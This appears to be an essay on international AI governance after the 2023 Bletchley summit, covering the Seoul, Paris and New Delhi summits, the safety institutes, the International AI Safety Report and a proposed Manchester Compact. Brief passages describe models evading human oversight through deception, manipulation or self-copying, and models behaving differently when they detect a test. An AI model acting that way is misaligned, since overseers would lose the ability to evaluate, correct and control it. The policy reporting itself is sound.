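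Before the summit, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a Financial Times interview reposted by Today in the Markets that leading companies wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning rules that would protect them from competitors. In a post quoted by Futurism, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting this. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) reports that he also feared scientists' "doomsday scenarios" were giving arguments to those who wanted to ban open-source research.

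Jean-Noël Barrot, the French digital minister, signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* alongside LeCun, as did Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI and more than 1,800 others. The signatories admitted that people could abuse open models but argued that the same was true of closed ones, and that public scrutiny made technology safer. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, was more concerned about who would own the industry. He told reporters that it would be "a failure for all of us" if one country had all the technology and companies. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister* quotes him as saying that innovation must come before regulation and that Europe needed its own OpenAI. China's delegation also favoured open release, and Bathgate observes in *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized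 global divides* that this put it on the same side as Meta.

Britain, however, had warned in its risk papers that nobody could monitor a model after its open release, and American security analysts also worried about misuse. Bengio told Reuters that bad actors could modify open models, leaving no guardrails to protect the public. Cuéllar accepted that open models might keep economic power from concentrating in a few companies, but he still described their firmest defenders at the summit as "a few puritans".

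LeCun may well have been right that some companies hoped for rules that would hurt their rivals, but their motives have no bearing on whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and Bengio was a university scientist. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* made a similar reply during the summit, noting that challengers to the big companies were also asking governments to intervene. But the joint statement does not answer the objection raised at the roundtables that nobody can withdraw an open model. Its case is stronger for models whose worst uses are tolerable, which in 2023 probably meant most models.

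The declaration never mentions open release, so it does not support LeCun's prediction about bans. The dispute over open release has continued. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI, finds that open models match closed ones within a few months. It recommends safeguards and public preparedness so that open release can continue where the risks are manageable. In July 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, one of the three executives LeCun had accused, called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques behind China's open models. He did not support a blanket ban, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

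### A text that binds nobody

The most common complaint was that the declaration lacked substance. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the outcome as "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute described the declaration as an agreement to keep meeting and talking. A comment from the University of Cambridge pointed to the lack of regulators with the power to step in at every stage of a model's development, as they do with new medicines. A researcher quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* noted that participants had discussed thresholds for dangerous systems without settling them.

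The lack of enforcement is easiest to see in the passage on human rights. Computer Weekly asked Le Maire how seriously to take it, given the human rights records of some countries that had agreed to it. He replied that the summit was "not the right place" to dispute such things. If that is so, and the declaration provides no other place to dispute them, the passage has no practical force.

LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reports Sunak's defence that binding requirements would probably be necessary, but that it was better to move quickly without laws for now. Le Maire similarly argued that nobody really knew the long-term risks. Martin thought people were judging Bletchley against an imaginary alternative, since nobody else had offered to host a better summit, and that the word "summit" had misled Europeans into expecting a binding text after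 a night of haggling.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers a more developed version of this defence. It takes nuclear governance as its model and gives AI summits three jobs: building a common understanding from shared evidence, giving governments an occasion to announce policies, and aligning national rules. Summit agreements could then deepen into common standards, comparable to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). On this view, countries first need a shared description of the danger, because they cannot agree on safeguards against something they describe differently.

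That is only half convincing, since the United States set thresholds the same week. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order depended on computing power, and CSIS notes that the threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Limited knowledge of AI therefore did not prevent a first, rough rule. Getting the United States and China to accept the same rule would have been far harder, and fewer countries would almost certainly have endorsed a text with thresholds. The argument from timing also depends on binding measures following later, but the declaration contains no deadline or trigger for them, only the hope of "meeting again in 2024".

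Later scholars have mostly accepted that the declaration is legally weak and looked for its value in the process it started. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of Britain's approach to AI regulation, concludes that Bletchley began "an iterative process of consensus-building" and says nobody disputed this. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey of international efforts, credits the summits with fostering consensus on key issues but counts the declaration among their "voluntary outcomes". The Opinio Juris assessment classes it as a political commitment to international collaboration. Such a commitment lasts only as long as governments care about it, and the assessment finds that Britain, which did the most to bring the declaration about, has since changed course.

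## What became of the commitments, 2024 to 2026

South Korea and Britain hosted the follow-up summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments and companies agreed three main texts there, each with different parties, and commentators often confuse them. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, for instance, counts 29 signatories at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul, but the Seoul figure is correct for the leaders' declaration, not the ministers' statement.

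### Three agreements in Seoul

| Text | Who agreed | China's part | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' declaration, 21 May | 10 countries and the EU | None | Support for linking AI safety institutes |
| Companies' commitments, 21 May | 16 companies | One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai | A promise to hold back models that are too dangerous |
| Ministers' statement, 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Joined the talks, did not sign | Two named severe risks and a plan for thresholds |

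The same governments that met with Sunak in the second-day session at Bletchley, which did not include China, adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The Seoul Declaration is vaguer about danger than the Bletchley Declaration. It refers to a "broad range of risks" and presents safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, but does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. It also calls for the protection of "democratic values", which China would hardly have accepted.

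The ministers' statement matters more. Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been at Bletchley, signed it. Brazil, China and Ireland are not listed as signatories. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that Chinese representatives attended in person and took part in that day's safety discussions, but does not explain why China did not sign.

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it had either of two abilities:

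- giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons
- evading human oversight, whether by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval

This wording is far more concrete than the "issues of control" in the Bletchley text, and it restores much of what negotiators had cut from the October 2023 draft. The ministers covered a model's "propensity" to evade oversight as well as its ability to do so. China's absence may have made such language easier to agree on. But 25 of the 27 countries had also agreed to the softer wording at Bletchley, so governments in general had probably become more comfortable with the subject in six months.

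The governments at Bletchley had listed cybersecurity among their special concerns, but the ministers in Seoul did not name cyberattacks as a severe risk, an omission that looks odd in hindsight.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the levels at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced. They would work with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. This was the closest the process had come to a deadline, though it was an ambition and covered only proposals.

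The companies' written commitments went further. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and nine others agreed to develop and deploy their models safely. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company would publish a safety framework before the French summit, explaining how it measured its models' risks and which it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those limits, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

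At Bletchley, governments had only encouraged developers to be open about their plans, so a promise to stop was an advance. The weakness is that each company sets its own limits, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", and decides whether it has exceeded them. Bengio welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them. Compliance was fair at first. CSIS found that many signatories had met their commitments by the French summit, although none presented its framework there.

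### Paris changes the subject

France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. It had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to attract investment, announcing commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France.

The final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), signed by 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, contains nothing like Bletchley's sentence on "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It does not mention frontier AI, biological weapons, loss of control, or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to have proposals for by then. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments "launched there". The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing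 was the risk to "information integrity", roughly the problem of false and misleading content.

The Paris summit took up much of what the organisers of Bletchley had set aside. The signatories agreed to create a network of observatories on AI and jobs, discussed AI's use of energy for the first time at one of these summits, and warned against market concentration. Critics of Bletchley had asked for attention to several of these issues, but now the people who worried about extreme risks felt shut out. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", as unions and rights groups had called Bletchley for the opposite reason.

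The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's statement. Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks earlier, and his vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to *Read*, The Spectator's transcript of the speech. He also said that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The Law Gazette notes that Washington declined to give its reasons for not signing. CSIS cites reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, which fits Vance's speech. The administration can't have been objecting to alarm about AI catastrophe, because the statement doesn't express any.

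Britain said almost the opposite. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports a government spokesperson's complaint that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, but not everyone believed this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with in the text. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

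RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* gives a kinder explanation, that Britain may have refused to sign the statement to defend the legacy of Bletchley. The statement gives this some support, since it does not deal with national security at all. But governments often sign statements they think incomplete, and Britain said it agreed with much of this one. Britain probably refused partly to avoid standing apart from the new American administration, though nobody has published evidence of this.

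The pattern of signatures reversed within nine months. China did not sign the Seoul statement, which was specific about severe risks, but it did sign the Paris statement, which was vague about them. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end.

India hosted another summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States and China, which once again supported the same text. The declaration calls for AI to be secure, trustworthy and robust, but it relies on voluntary measures and doesn't warn of catastrophe as Bletchley's did. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

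### Testing without powers

The testing agreement that Sunak's smaller group reached on the second day at Bletchley has lasted better than the declaration's promises of joint work on risk. It gave governments a role in testing powerful models before and after release, which companies had largely done themselves. The same ten countries and the EU carried it forward at the AI Seoul Summit in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which refers back to the Bletchley session and is annexed to the leaders' declaration. The statement led to a network of safety institutes whose members, according to the UK government, would share what they knew about models' capabilities and limitations and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents".

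In late 2024, as the agreement had envisaged, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them.

In 2025 the British and American AI safety institutes and their international network all dropped "safety" from their names. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not work on bias or free speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American body has since changed its name again. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an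 Associated Press report, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had said in September 2026 that he would officially rename AI "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026).

Britain renamed its institute, but the new name mostly confirmed the focus on misuse and loss of control that the government had chosen before Bletchley. Budgets are better evidence than names of what an institute does. The American centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the leading developers are American.

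Around the time of the Paris summit, China set up a body that CSIS describes as an answer to calls for a Chinese safety institute, though one that works differently from the British and American institutes. But the joint arrangement for testing models has never included China, the second most important country in AI.

It also still depends on companies' goodwill. In November 2026, the British prime minister was asking developers to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

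### The shared evidence

Of the commitments made in 2023, governments have most clearly delivered the scientific assessment of advanced AI that they commissioned at Bletchley. It is chaired by Bengio and now called the International AI Safety Report. He and his colleagues published an interim version before the Seoul summit and the first full edition, which had over a hundred contributors, a week before the Paris summit. They published a second edition before the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

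The second edition, in 2026, presented stronger evidence on misuse than the British discussion paper, which had found no proof that chatbots gave attackers extra help with biological weapons. It reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. This did not prove that a novice could succeed, but the evidence on cyberattacks was more direct, since criminals and state-backed groups were already using AI in their operations.

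The experts still disagreed about how likely loss of control was. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities it would require but were improving at relevant ones, such as working for long periods without supervision. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, much as in GO-Science's "knife edge" scenario. This weakens the testing agreement too, because a good result may show only how a model behaves during a test.

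### GO-Science looks at 2030 again

GO-Science replaced its 2023 scenarios in June 2026. In the new ones, it warns of "potentially even existential harms" if governments do not intervene. The warning is qualified by "potentially", and scenarios are not forecasts. But in 2023 the office had said only that it could not rule out the danger, and by 2026 it was telling ministers to act against it.

The main reason is the speed of progress. GO-Science cites a rise in the length of software tasks that models can complete, from about 4 minutes to 12 hours in two years. Researchers measure length by how long a skilled person would need, and they usually count a model as able to complete a task if it succeeds about half the time. The increase is 180-fold, a doubling roughly every three months.

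The measure covers only software, where a computer can often check the answer, and a model that fails half the time needs supervision. It also doesn't show what a model is disposed to do, and the argument about loss of control depends on both disposition and capability. But the low capability of AI agents was one of the stronger reasons for calm in 2023, and that reason has mostly disappeared.

In a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. The institute considered it highly uncertain whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. It believed, again with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control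 them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham had already decided to make AI the main subject of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. In September he presented Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cited Politico. He also argued that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions on AI, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026).

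Parliament was moving the same way. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, a report on AI safety. Twelve days later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where senior MPs question the prime minister. He read out parts of the institute's letter and proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will sign at its summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

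1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

This list is shorter and more demanding than the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023 the governments worried about control and resolved to understand the problem, whereas Burnham wants them to agree that people must always keep control. Rapid reporting of incidents and outside checks on developers would also be new as shared international commitments, and he suggested that the experts might work inside the companies. The proposals have little detail so far. He called them the start of a conversation, and the announcement does not cover who would enforce them or whether they would be binding.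 The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

Burnham was also more certain than his advisers. He told MPs that the world was "at the tipping point", whereas the institute had twice stressed its uncertainty. His strongest evidence concerned misuse. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and AI tools had apparently helped someone cripple systems at the Department for Work and Pensions. British intelligence had predicted something close to this in its 2023 assessments.

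MPs pressed Andy Burnham on whether the companies would cooperate. According to a transcript of the exchange, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Labour MP Liam Byrne welcomed the four principles as an echo of his committee's report. He then complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies had told him intervention was needed. He did not address the redactions, which bear directly on his second and third guardrails.

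The United States is the larger obstacle. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, posting in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He favours self-regulation by industry and has made winning the race against China a national priority. The Biden administration competed with Britain for leadership at Bletchley but shared its aim. Burnham has to persuade an administration that rejects that aim, so an agreement with the whole G20 looks unlikely unless the text commits members to very little or the administration changes its position.

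China may be easier to bring into talks than to satisfy. It agreed to the texts at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China would like to base in Shanghai. It therefore supports global governance in principle, but prefers institutions it helps to design. The fourth guardrail could be the hardest for it to accept. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", but Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, and Wu Zhaohui had defended that practice at Bletchley.
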